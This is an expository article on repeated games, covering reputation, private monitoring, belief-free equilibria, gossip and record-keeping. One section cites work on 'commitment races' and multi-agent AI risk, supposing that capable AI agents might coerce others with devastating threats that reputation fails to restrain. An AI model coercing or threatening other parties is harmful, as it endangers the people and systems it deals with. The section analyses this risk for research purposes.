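# Private monitoring and separate reputations in repeated dealings with many partners

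## Reputation among many partners and what each of them can see

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about how it will act, given what they know of its past. Reputation matters most where no court will enforce a promise and the same parties expect to meet again, as with traders in a foreign port, firms in a cartel or states under a treaty. If a player cheats or bullies one partner, others who hear of it may stop dealing with that player. Fear of this can deter the player, and the strength of that deterrent depends on who would hear. Economists study the question with repeated games, and they call the case where partners see different things private monitoring.

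A bargainer trades with fifty partners on regular terms, and each relationship is worth something to both sides. At any point the bargainer can demand a large one-off concession from one partner and threaten serious harm if the partner refuses. If the partner believes the threat and gives in, the bargainer gains at once but loses that partner for good. Whether the threat was worth making then depends on how the other forty-nine react, and they can react only if they learn of it.

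### Repeated games and monitoring

In a repeated game, players play the same game, called the stage game, every period, so conduct today can be rewarded or punished later. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight players put on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another period, so a low δ may mean that players are impatient or that the game is likely to end soon.

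Models differ in what players see. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every action, as if all fifty partners sat in on each negotiation. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of past actions, though it may be noisy. For example, rival producers cannot observe each other's output, but they all see the same market price. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal and does not know what the others saw. When a supplier quotes prices by telephone, for instance, each customer hears only its own quote. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) gives secret price-cutting as an application and attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of shared information. The extreme case is informational isolation, in which each partner observes only its own dealings with the common player.

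The best-known result in the field, the folk theorem, assumes perfect monitoring in its basic form. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain nearly any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. These include outcomes where one party collects most of the surplus and the others accept it, so repetition alone does not guarantee restraint, although people often cite the theorem as grounds for optimism about cooperation.

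### Aggressive commitments

This section tests the claim that concern for reputation restrains aggressive commitments. A player makes a commitment by binding itself to a future course, such as carrying out a threat if the other side refuses. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how several agents who notice this advantage rush to bind themselves first, before they have thought very much. Two incompatible commitments can then lock both sides into a fight that neither wanted. The post is mainly about artificial general intelligence, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems among seven risk factors for systems of many AI agents.

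Kokotajlo grants that reputation keeps such behaviour in check in most ordinary circumstances. Even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites much more bullying later. In that example the victim protects a reputation for not giving way, whereas the restraint discussed here works mainly on the bully, who stands to lose the company of everyone who hears. Kokotajlo suspects that reputation may be too weak among very capable AI systems, partly because their threats could be more devastating, and partly because such a system may not believe that it lives among powerful peers who would exploit a show of weakness. The post labels these claims as tentative. The matter is still open. Within days of the April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

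### The price of coercing one partner

A short calculation shows how reputation could do the restraining. Let coercing one partner bring a one-off gain of g. Let each relationship be worth v per period to the coercer, over and above having no relationship at all. A partner who withdraws from next period onward then costs the coercer

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = (δ/(1−δ)) · v.

The victim withdraws for certain. Of the other N−1 partners, a share q learn of the episode and withdraw too, so the coercer loses 1 + q(N−1) relationships in all. The loss deters coercion if

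g ≤ (δ/(1−δ)) · v · (1 + q(N−1)).

This incentive constraint requires that the gain from misbehaving now be no larger than the future loss it causes. Wolitzky gives a condition of the same form for the simplest equilibria of repeated games, in which any deviation ends cooperation for good.

With δ = 0.9, v = 1 and N = 50, the factor δ/(1−δ) is 9, so losing a partner means losing 9 in discounted future payoffs. The threat of withdrawal deters gains of up to 9 if only the victim reacts and up to 450 if everyone does. A gain of 40 becomes unprofitable once q reaches about 7%, which in whole numbers means four of the other 49 partners. With less patience, the required share is much higher: at δ = 0.5, losing a partner means losing only 1, and about 80% of the others would have to leave to deter the same gain.

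Among patient players, a modest amount of gossip does much to sustain cooperation. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) makes a similar point about communities in which the same two people rarely meet. A person's standing in the whole group can still serve as a bond for honest behaviour toward each member.

### When the coercer knows who will be seen

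The formula uses a single q for all partners, but the fifty could instead be of two kinds. Ten of them (20%) might be observed partners, meaning that all the others learn of whatever the coercer does to one of them and withdraw. The remaining forty would be unobserved partners, whose treatment no third party ever learns of. The average q is then 20%. With that average in the formula, the threat of withdrawal appears to deter coercion for any gain up to 97, including a gain of 10.

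But the coercer can tell the two kinds of partner apart, so it does not have to decide by the average. It loses 450 if it coerces an observed partner. If it coerces an unobserved one, it gains 10 and loses only that relationship, which is worth 9. It therefore coerces the forty unobserved partners, for a net gain of 1 each, and leaves alone the ten observed ones, who continue to think well of it. Raising the observed share to 90% would not protect the five partners who remained unobserved, because the incentive constraint has to hold for each partner separately, with that partner's own q.

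Reputation segmentation means keeping different reputations with different audiences by behaving differently where each can see. It requires that audiences see different things and that the coercer knows in advance what each can see. It can be fragile when the gain from coercion is small. At a gain of 10, a one-in-nine chance that a single outsider hears and withdraws is enough to wipe out the profit from an unobserved victim, though at a gain of 40 the coercer would still profit.

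Suppose instead that visibility is noisy, so that one victim in five will turn out to have been visible, but nobody, including the coercer, knows beforehand which. Each act of coercion then carries a one-in-five chance of losing 450 and a four-in-five chance of losing 9. The expected loss is about 97, far more than the gain of 10. Average leakage is the same as before, but it now deters coercion because the coercer cannot pick victims who will not be visible.

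Under anonymity, partners cannot link conduct to a name. Wolitzky points out that if a cheat can quit a trading platform and rejoin under a new name, its prospects can never fall below those of a newcomer. A player that segments its reputation, by contrast, needs to keep its name so that its good conduct with one observed partner counts with the next.

Differences in treatment are not always a sign of segmentation. A seller may charge large customers less than small ones and print the discount in its price list. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of medieval merchants and the rulers whose cities they visited, Greif defines abuse as any loss to the merchant beyond the agreed rate of tax. By that standard, a ruler who agrees different taxes with different merchants has abused nobody. Abuse can also be selective without being hidden. Around 1050 the ruler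 of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff where Islamic law specified 5%. The traders all knew of it, sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and got the extra tariff removed within about a year. A rough test for segmentation is whether the player would lose if its partners compared how they were treated, though a seller with good reasons for its discounts may also prefer not to advertise them.

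A player can have several reputations even when everyone sees everything. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that when a state breaks a treaty, other states revise their estimate of it only for agreements that have similar sources of fluctuating cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke. They compare this to a teenager who botches a website. A neighbour who has known him for years concludes that he cannot program, but still trusts him with the house keys. These reputations differ because of what observers infer, whereas in segmentation they differ because of what observers can see.

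### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the possibility of coercing several partners at once. A player that can coerce all fifty in the same period gains 50g and loses 450, so the condition becomes g ≤ 9, the same as with a single partner. Wolitzky sets out the general result, Bernheim and Whinston's "irrelevance theorem", which holds that with identical games, additive payoffs and perfect monitoring, playing more games at once doesn't make cooperation easier. Coercing only some of the partners can also be profitable. At a gain of 40 each, coercing twelve in the same period gains 480 and loses 450, even if every partner sees it. Extra partners add deterrence when opportunities for coercion arrive one at a time, because a deviation then brings one gain but can still end every relationship. This weakens the hope that reputation will restrain commitment races,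 since a commitment of the kind Kokotajlo describes may well be a general policy toward everybody.

The formula also gives every relationship the same value. In Greif's model the merchants visiting a city are interchangeable, and total trade f(x) rises with their number x up to a peak at the efficient volume x*. At the peak f′(x*) = 0, so the marginal merchant's future taxes are worth nothing to the ruler. However patient the ruler is, cheating a few merchants saves the cost of protecting them and forfeits no future revenue unless merchants withdraw on a large scale. This is true when the merchants are informationally isolated, and also when news of each abuse reaches some fixed multiple of the number cheated, because a small multiple of a negligible group is still negligible.

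News also takes time to reach outsiders. If it reaches an outsider ten periods late, that outsider's withdrawal reduces the coercer's discounted payoff by about 3 instead of 9, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9.

Outsiders who do hear may still have reasons to stay. Wolitzky reviews a model of informal lending, by Karlan and colleagues, in which a borrower who defaults pays third parties to keep up relations. In the fifty-partner example, a coercer that gains 40 and loses its victim has 31 left. If four others threaten to leave, it can offer each of them up to 7.75 to stay without losing overall. Greif describes a similar weakness in boycotts. Once most merchants have left, those who remain are worth more to the ruler, who can then credibly promise to treat them well. Greif concludes that merchant guilds may have needed the power to punish members who broke an embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord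 (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reply that restricting membership was enough. Outsiders may even respond to a successful threat by yielding sooner, if the coercer earns a reputation for toughness. However, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987), in *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, found that a player in that position need not prefer visibility to informational isolation.

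Finally, the unobserved partners in the example are rather naive. If they know that nobody else can see how the coercer treats them, and that coercion gains it 10 and loses it 9, they should expect to be coerced and stay away. The coercer then loses forty relationships, worth 360 in future trade, because it has an option worth 40. It would let others see how it treats these partners if it could.

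Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, reach a related result without coercion. Their agent serves two audiences with opposed tastes and takes two actions each period, both of which matter to both audiences. When both audiences see both actions, concern for reputation leaves the agent better off than in a one-shot game, because it can settle on a compromise that each audience values somewhat. When each audience sees only one action, the agent is tempted to tailor each action to the audience that sees it, at some loss to itself. The other audience expects this and pays less. Having a reputation to protect then never makes the agent better off and can make it worse off, so it may do best to give up one audience altogether.

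## Cooperation when each player has different noisy evidence

In the fifty-partner example, each partner either learned of an act of coercion or heard nothing. Evidence about conduct is often less clear. When a firm's sales fall, the cause may be a rival's secret discount or weak demand that month, and the rival does not know the firm's sales. Such noise makes punishment hard to organise even between two players.

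The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator gets −0.5. A player therefore earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does. After each round, each player receives a signal of what the other did. The signal is wrong 5% of the time, and the two players' errors are independent. The payoffs are averages, and a player learns no more from its actual earnings in a round than from its signal. The discount factor is δ = 0.9, so if both players cooperate for ever, the game is worth 10 to each.

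### Why a bad signal goes unpunished

If both players see both signals, they can use a "grim trigger": cooperate until either signal is bad, then defect for ever. Players will carry out this punishment because each knows that the other saw the bad signal too and expects the other to defect, so defecting is the best reply. The strategy is wasteful because errors end cooperation with a probability of almost 10% per round, which cuts each player's expected total from 10 to about 5.3. But it deters cheating, since a player who defects from the start gets only about 1.6.

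Now each player, A and B, sees only its own signal of the other's action. Both are supposed to cooperate in the first round, but A gets a bad signal. A knows B's strategy, so A knows that the signal is an error. B's signal about A is correct with probability 95%, so B probably saw nothing wrong and will go on cooperating. A can expect about 1.5 from then on if it punishes, as the grim trigger requires, and about 4.8 if it ignores the signal and keeps cooperating, so it is better off ignoring the signal. But B can work this out, and if A is going to ignore a bad signal, B gains 0.5 by defecting in the first round and loses nothing later. Cooperation in the first round therefore fails.

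Changing the length or severity of the punishment does not help. A's estimate of what B will do next is the same after a good signal as after a bad one, so A has no strict reason to respond to them differently. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 2000) credits Matsushima (1991) with the general result that, when signals are independent, an equilibrium without randomising consists of a stage-game equilibrium in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means permanent defection. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) adds that Matsushima's result requires players not to let their conduct depend on parts of their private history that have no bearing on their payoffs.

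Much of the difficulty arises because the players' signals are independent. If instead a slump in demand cuts both firms' sales, a firm with bad sales can infer that its rival probably had bad sales too, and the two can start a punishment together. Heller cites several papers which show that equilibria of the public game remain equilibria when private signals are almost perfectly correlated, as long as the strategies depend on only a limited number of past periods.

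### Randomising at the start

A's bad signal was worthless because A was already certain of what B had done. In 1997 Sekiguchi published the first positive result for these games, and it works by removing that certainty. Each player secretly picks one of two plans at the outset. It defects for ever with probability m, and otherwise it plays the grim trigger. The value of m has to leave the other player indifferent between the two plans. With accurate signals, that means

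(1−m)/(1−δ) − 0.5m = 1.5(1−m).

The left side is the payoff from grim trigger, which earns 1 in every round against another trigger player and loses 0.5 once against a defector. The right side is the payoff from defecting, which earns 1.5 once against a trigger player. At δ = 0.35, the solution is m ≈ 7%.

A bad signal in the first round is now informative. If signals are wrong 5% of the time, it raises the probability that B is a defector from 7% to about 59%, and if they are wrong 1% of the time, to about 88%. A bad signal that arrives later, after a run of good ones, could be an error, or B could have received a false bad signal one round earlier and switched to defecting. These two explanations are equally likely, and B is defecting in every other explanation too. So A puts the chance that B is defecting at one half or more, well above the 7% at which A would be indifferent, and A defects.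 B has probably noticed A's defection after that, so A has no reason to return to cooperating.

The construction needs fairly impatient players. At δ = 0.9 the same equation gives m ≈ 94%, so almost nobody would begin by cooperating. Sekiguchi uses a result of Ellison's to deal with patient players. Here, the players could split the rounds into ten games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as the first game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as the second, and keep a separate history for each. Each game then has an effective discount factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

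Errors also have to be much rarer than m. Sekiguchi obtained near-complete cooperation when signals are nearly perfect, which is less than a folk theorem. The method extends to larger groups. Sekiguchi applies it to a ring of traders, each of whom supplies the next and sees only the quality of the goods it receives. A trader who cheats suffers only after the defections have spread around the ring to its own supplier. With the payoffs above and nearly accurate signals, ten traders need a discount factor of about 0.89, whereas two need about 0.33.

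### Making beliefs irrelevant

Sekiguchi's proof has to track each player's beliefs about the other after every possible history. Ely and Välimäki (1999) avoided this by using strategies for which those beliefs don't matter. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) generalised the idea in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. They call an equilibrium belief-free if, after every history, each player's plan is a best reply to the other's plan whatever the other has seen, so learning what the other had seen would give a player no reason to change plans.

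A simple version fits the running example. At any time a player is either friendly or hostile. A friendly player cooperates, and if it gets a bad signal it turns hostile with probability p. A hostile player defects, and if it gets a good signal it turns friendly with probability r. Let F be A's expected total payoff when B is currently friendly, and H the same when B is hostile. By defecting against a friendly B, A gains 0.5 at once but raises the chance of a bad signal from 5% to 95%. A is indifferent if

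0.5 = δ × 0.9 × p × (F − H).

Against a hostile B, cooperating costs A 0.5 and raises the chance of a good signal from 5% to 95%. A is indifferent if

0.5 = δ × 0.9 × r × (F − H).

The values F and H follow from what A gets by cooperating with a friendly B and defecting against a hostile one:

F = 1 + δ[F − 0.05p(F − H)]

H = 0 + δ[H + 0.05r(F − H)].

At δ = 0.9 the solution is F ≈ 9.72, H ≈ 0.28 and p = r ≈ 6.5%. B ignores more than nine bad signals in ten, and the occasional reaction just offsets the temptation to defect. A does equally well by cooperating or defecting in either case, so A never has to guess what B saw, and following the same rule as B is a best reply. If both start friendly, each expects 9.72 out of a possible 10, far more than the 5.3 from the grim trigger with public signals, mainly because these punishments are rare and reversible.

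### Extending the folk theorem

Ely and Välimäki used strategies of this kind to prove the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma when players are patient and signals are accurate. Ely and colleagues worked out every payoff that belief-free equilibria can produce, and found that in most other games the set of these payoffs is too small for a folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

In 2006 Hörner and Olszewski removed the need for players to be indifferent in every round by grouping rounds into long blocks. Players have to be indifferent between plans only at the start of a block, and within it a player may strictly prefer one action because of its beliefs. This gave them a folk theorem for games in general, as long as private monitoring is almost perfect.

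Judging a partner over a block of rounds can also make up for poor signals. Ely and colleagues describe how Matsushima added a review phase to Ely and Välimäki's strategies, so that the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma holds even when independent signals are barely informative. If a signal is wrong 45% of the time, one bad signal is weak evidence of cheating. But over 1,000 rounds, an honest partner produces about 450 bad signals and a constant cheat about 550, and chance typically moves each count by only about 16.

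*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) gives the most general result. It proves that the folk theorem holds for two-player games, apart from exceptional cases, if each player's signal can take enough different values. Players need neither a shared randomising device nor cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. An earlier version, Sugaya (2011), covers any number of players, but considers only pure strategies when defining the lowest payoff a player can be held to.

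Another way to escape the problem is to let players buy better evidence. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004), a player can pay to see exactly what the others did, and nobody else can tell whether it looked. Under the grim trigger, nobody would pay in the first round, because everyone already expects cooperation. Nobody would pay in Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium either, because defecting is always among the best actions and the information could not lead to a better choice. Miyagawa and colleagues construct different equilibria, in which players check on each other only periodically, and prove a folk theorem for any cost of looking, though a higher cost requires more patient players.

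### Reporting what each player saw

Players who can talk can solve this problem more directly by announcing their private signals publicly, as cartel members do when they exchange sales figures. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) model such announcements. Once A announces a bad signal, both players know that a punishment is due and can coordinate on it as they would under public monitoring.

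In the first round of the example, A knows that the bad signal is an error, so A will not report it if doing so starts a punishment that hurts both players. Heller explains that in the 1998 equilibria, each player has a strict reason to cooperate in the game itself but is always indifferent between reporting truthfully and lying, whatever the others report. A's report affects B's future payoffs but not A's own. Kandori and Matsushima limit the loss from punishment by transferring what the accused player loses to other players. Compte instead relies on statistical tests accurate enough to make the loss from mistaken punishment negligible.

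Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies players who interact only with their neighbours on a network and observe only their own payoff in each period. With free communication, the folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same set of neighbours. When two players have the same neighbours, those harmed by a deviation may be unable to tell which of the two was responsible. A network of fifty partners around one bargainer does not meet this condition, because each partner's only neighbour is the bargainer. However, the bargainer in this example sees each deal separately, so it can tell its partners apart.

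*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tests whether people make good use of pooled signals. Students in Konstanz played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the analysis uses data from 136 of them. Everyone saw both signals, as if all players had reported truthfully, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment the two signals always matched when the players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In the other treatment the signals were independent. The game continued after each round with probability 0.8. Cooperation based on mismatches can be an equilibrium once that probability reaches 0.54, whereas with independent signals even the grim trigger would need 0.81.

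More than half of the subjects in the first treatment understood the value of mismatches and based their strategy on them. Yet cooperation was no higher than in the treatment with independent signals. Most of the subjects who used mismatches never forgave one, which set off many punishments, while the subjects with independent signals left many bad signals unpunished, and this leniency helped cooperation about as much as the better evidence did.

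### How fragile the solutions are

The equilibria without talk require exact indifference, which depends on δ. In the friendly-and-hostile example, p must be about 6.5% at δ = 0.9 but about 3.1% at δ = 0.95. If both players use 6.5% but A's δ is slightly above 0.9, A strictly prefers to cooperate at all times, so it will not do its share of the punishing. If A's δ is slightly below 0.9, A always defects.

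Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, turn this into a general test by asking which equilibria remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor δ. A slightly weakened folk theorem passes under perfect monitoring, but with independent private signals in the prisoner's dilemma, only permanent defection does. This is a serious objection because δ often stands for the chance that a relationship will continue, which players can at best estimate. The existence theorems still hold, but they are a poor guide to what players who are unsure of δ could do.

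Heller objects that a few players who try another strategy can upset such an equilibrium in a large population. In the running example, a newcomer who always defects earns exactly as much against the existing players as they earn against each other, because their strategies make everyone indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Against other newcomers, it earns more than the existing players do, since it never cooperates with a defector. Defectors therefore spread. Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it merely repeats stage-game equilibria, and that in the prisoner's dilemma and many public-good games such equilibria also fail a much milder test. Some equilibria in the style of Sekiguchi's fail it too. The 1998 equilibria with public reports pass, because players there have strict reasons to cooperate, and so do some equilibria with correlated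 signals. When Heller wrote, it was not known whether players with independent signals and no communication could cooperate in a stable way.

Heller summarises a similar negative theorem by Peski. Peski assumes that strategies look back only a finite number of periods, that small random shocks alter each player's payoffs every period, and that there are infinitely many signals, connected closely enough that a slight change in one player's signal only slightly changes its beliefs about what the others saw. Every equilibrium then consists of stage-game equilibria. The shocks undermine cooperation because a player who would otherwise be indifferent between actions now chooses according to the shock instead of its evidence about the other player.

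The little experimental evidence that Heller cites does not favour belief-free play either. In belief-free play, milder punishment is enough when signals are more accurate. In the example, p falls from about 14% when signals are wrong 20% of the time to 6.5% when they are wrong 5% of the time. But in an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

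### Large groups and information per head

Folk theorems usually hold the number of players fixed and let the discount factor δ approach 1. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) let group size, δ and the quality of monitoring all vary together. They begin with a group that sees one public signal per period, which shows only whether anyone defected. If players never make mistakes, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because any one defection changes it. But if each player defects by accident 5% of the time, a player's action affects the signal only when all the others cooperate. The chance of that is about 8% in a group of 50 and about 1 in 27,000 in a group of 200.

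Their measure of information is channel capacity, C. It is the largest amount by which the signals can reduce uncertainty about what the players actually did, where some independent noise affects each player's conduct. With N players, they prove that in any equilibrium

average gain from defecting ≤ K × √[(δ/(1−δ)) × (C/N)].

The left side is the average short-term gain that players forgo by behaving as the equilibrium requires. K depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If information per player, C/N, is much smaller than 1−δ, the right side is close to zero, and players do roughly what suits them in the short term. The square root appears because longer reviews limit how much patience helps. A more patient player will respond to a review of its conduct over more periods, but one period's conduct is less likely to change the result of a longer review.

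The bound is close to the best possible. If random audits reveal each player's conduct with probability C/N, a folk theorem holds once (1−δ)N log N/C is small enough, which differs from the condition for failure only by the factor log N. How C changes with the size of the group depends on what the signals describe. When everyone watches one aggregate, such as a market price, C stays roughly constant as the group grows, so 1/(1−δ) has to rise in proportion to N. C grows with N when each player has a separate rating, as on eBay, and large groups are then at no disadvantage.

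Punishment also has to be individual. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if all players are rewarded and punished together, as in a price war, cooperation requires 1/(1−δ) to be exponentially large in N. They give the example of the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members and does not rely on collective punishment. It monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules.

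The upper bound also applies to private monitoring. It holds even if a mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player, so no way of sharing evidence can make up for a shortage of it. Evidence may also be plentiful but scattered among the group's members, which Sugaya and Wolitzky treat as a different obstacle.

The fifty partners of one bargainer are in that second position, since each has its own evidence of how the bargainer treated it. Cooperation is still possible under private monitoring, and if the partners are patient, they mostly need to communicate. However, communication works in the 1998 theorems because no player gains or loses by what it reports. That condition fails for a partner that expects the bargainer to retaliate against complaints.

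## Records and word of mouth among strangers

A partner who is afraid to complain can still treat the next person they meet differently. If the partners also deal with one another, this change in behavior may be enough to discipline them all. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) gave an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only their own experience.

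### Contagion

Suppose fifty players pair off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. They do not know who their partners are and learn nothing about the other pairs. The payoffs are those of the previous section's example, except that the gain from exploiting a cooperator is now g and the loss from cooperating with a defector is now l, instead of 0.5 each. Under Kandori's rule, players cooperate until they meet a defection and defect against everyone after that.

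A single defection then spreads through the community. The victim and the original defector both defect in the next round, and each will probably cause another player to start defecting. About half of the fifty players are defecting after five rounds, and nearly all after eight. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a player who starts this process and keeps defecting can expect a total payoff of a little over 6, compared with 10 from cooperating forever. Doubling the size of the community adds only about one round to the spread, so the threat weakens slowly as communities grow. With these values of g and δ, it stops deterring defection at around 2,000 players.

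It is less clear that victims would follow the rule by defecting. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that someone who meets a defection in the first round believes that at most one other player has started defecting. Defecting in the second round would probably gain the victim g, but it would also speed up the collapse of cooperation, which a patient victim may prefer to slow down. If l is large, cooperating is too risky for a victim who might meet a defector, so the victim follows the rule. But the necessary l becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

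Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. The chance of an amnesty is just high enough to make a player in a fully cooperative community indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player who has already met a defection then prefers to defect, because causing one more person to defect does less harm when defection is already spreading. In the example, a player without amnesties would be indifferent at a discount factor of about 0.8, so players with δ = 0.9 need an amnesty about once every nine rounds. Patient players can also do without the public draw if they split the rounds into separate games, as in the previous section.

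Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because defecting is always the better choice in the short run. A buyer who has received poor goods from one seller would lose by refusing to buy from the next, who is probably honest. Victims of coercion are often in the buyer's position. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solved this problem for large communities of patient players. As Pei describes it, buyers who meet a cheat early on keep buying until a set date. By then they can assume that many sellers have started cheating, so they no longer lose much by refusing to buy.

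Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. If each of the fifty players defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, there is an accidental defection about every twenty rounds. The first would end cooperation for good if there were no amnesties to let it soon resume. But Wolitzky notes that this works only if mistakes are rare in the community as a whole. Among 5,000 players with the same error rate, about five would defect by accident in every round.

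Amnesties cannot cope with a player who always defects, because defection starts spreading again in the next round. Other players also know that this could happen. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, credit Ellison with the point that a single such player can undo cooperation based on contagion in a large population, since the others will think defection has probably begun to spread even after they meet many cooperative partners in a row.

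Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, extend this to every equilibrium. If each player has even a small independent chance of being a commitment type that always defects, cooperation almost disappears in a large anonymous community, however patient the players are. A rational player who always defects affects the community exactly as one more commitment type would. In a large community, one more barely changes how others behave, so the player loses almost nothing by defecting.

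Cooperation is easier if players can recognise each other and the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then enforce cooperation on its own. If pairs meet rarely, a player learns about only one other member per round and needs roughly as many rounds as there are members to check on everyone. Gossip removes this limit. Wolitzky reports that if partners can tell each other their opinion of every other member before they play, sufficiently patient players can cooperate despite the commitment types.

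### What a record has to contain

Gossip gives a new partner a record to consult, and many communities keep more formal records. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) study how much information such records must contain to support cooperation. In their model, members of a very large population pair off at random, and newcomers replace those who leave. Partners see only each other's records. The results below assume that members live long and recording errors are rare, the conditions most favorable to cooperation.

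A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions. Seller ratings on eBay come close to this. If the record shows a defection, the player may have exploited a cooperative partner or may have been punishing a known cheat. A reader cannot tell which, so any penalty for exploitation also falls on justified retaliation.

Let L be the future payoff that a player loses when a defection goes on its record. The player will cooperate with a cooperative partner only if L > g. But the community also needs its members to punish defectors by defecting against them, and a player will do so only if the loss it avoids, l, is larger than L. Both conditions can hold only if g < l. Economists call this complementarity, because a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. If g ≥ l, Clark and colleagues show that universal defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning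 one in which every player strictly prefers its prescribed action. The running example, with g = l = 0.5, narrowly fails the condition g < l, as does any exchange of favours in which helping requires the same sacrifice whatever the partner does.

A second-order record also includes the partner's action in each encounter, and it can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. A player stays in good standing while its record shows only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Players in good standing cooperate with each other, and both partners defect if either is in bad standing. Punishing a cheat doesn't damage the punisher's standing, because the cheat defects too and the record shows mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperating partner loses good standing, because the record shows that only one side defected. The record doesn't need to include the partner's standing,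 since the partner's action reveals it.

### When a list of the player's own actions is enough

With first-order records that contain errors, g < l is necessary but not sufficient. Clark and colleagues consider strict equilibria in which partners never settle for one stable outcome when another would suit both of them better. Cooperation can then become almost universal if

g < l, and either g < 1 or l > g + g².

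Otherwise nobody cooperates. At g = 0.5, raising l from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to make cooperation possible. At g = 2, l has to exceed 6, so no cooperation is possible at l = 5, but almost full cooperation is possible at l = 7.

The condition follows from the mix of players that such an equilibrium needs. Some players defect against everyone. Conditional cooperators, a share P of the population, do whatever they expect their partner to do. Supercooperators, a share S, cooperate even with a partner who is about to defect. A lifelong defector earns 1 + g from each supercooperator and nothing from anyone else. S(1 + g) must therefore be less than 1, or newcomers would do best to defect all their lives. For conditional cooperators to resist temptation, it must also be true that

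P + S(l − g) > g.

If g is 1 or more, P alone can't satisfy this, so the community needs some supercooperators. At g = 2, S must be below one third. If S is one third and everyone else is a conditional cooperator, the left side equals l/3, which exceeds 2 only if l > 6.

In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for g ≥ 1, a player with a certain number of defections on their record becomes a supercooperator. One more recorded defection would make them a permanent outcast, so they cooperate even with a defector, losing l, rather than risk that entry. Fewer players then become outcasts, so the others have fewer defectors to punish and collect fewer bad entries themselves. This is an uncomfortable defence against coercion, because the community depends on members whom anyone can exploit and whose records identify them.

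All of this assumes that players can punish only by defecting. Suppose they can also walk away, which leaves both partners worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperative partner, so the community can ignore exits and penalise only defections. First-order records are then enough in every prisoner's dilemma. The fifty partners in the opening example punish the bargainer by withdrawing, so a list of its past acts would serve them well. But if the bargainer coerces partners by threatening to withdraw, it can profit from an exit, and readers of its record again cannot tell abuse from punishment.

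### Seeing a few past encounters

In Heller and Mohlin's model, players have much less information. Before each encounter, a player sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's past. Most players are very patient, and a few are commitment types. If g > l, the patient players all defect, however large k is. If g < l, two observations are enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some cooperate and others defect. With only one observation, cooperation also requires g < 1.

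In the worked example, g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, and the commitment types choose at random. A partner with one defection in the sample is a commitment type a third of the time, so it will defect with probability one sixth. Defecting against this partner therefore gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3 on average. However, an average of two future partners will see the defection. If a share q of players defect after seeing one defection, the expected loss is 2 × q × 4 = 8q, because a partner's defection turns a payoff of 1 into −3. The gain equals the loss when q is one sixth. If everyone punished a single defection, each defection would provoke about two more, and cooperation would break down.

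A game with g = 2 and l = 5 permits cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model but not in that of Clark and colleagues, mainly because Heller and Mohlin allow players to be indifferent after seeing one defection, whereas Clark and colleagues require strict equilibria. Indifference weakened the belief-free equilibria in the previous section, but Heller and Mohlin's equilibria survive when a small group tries another strategy.

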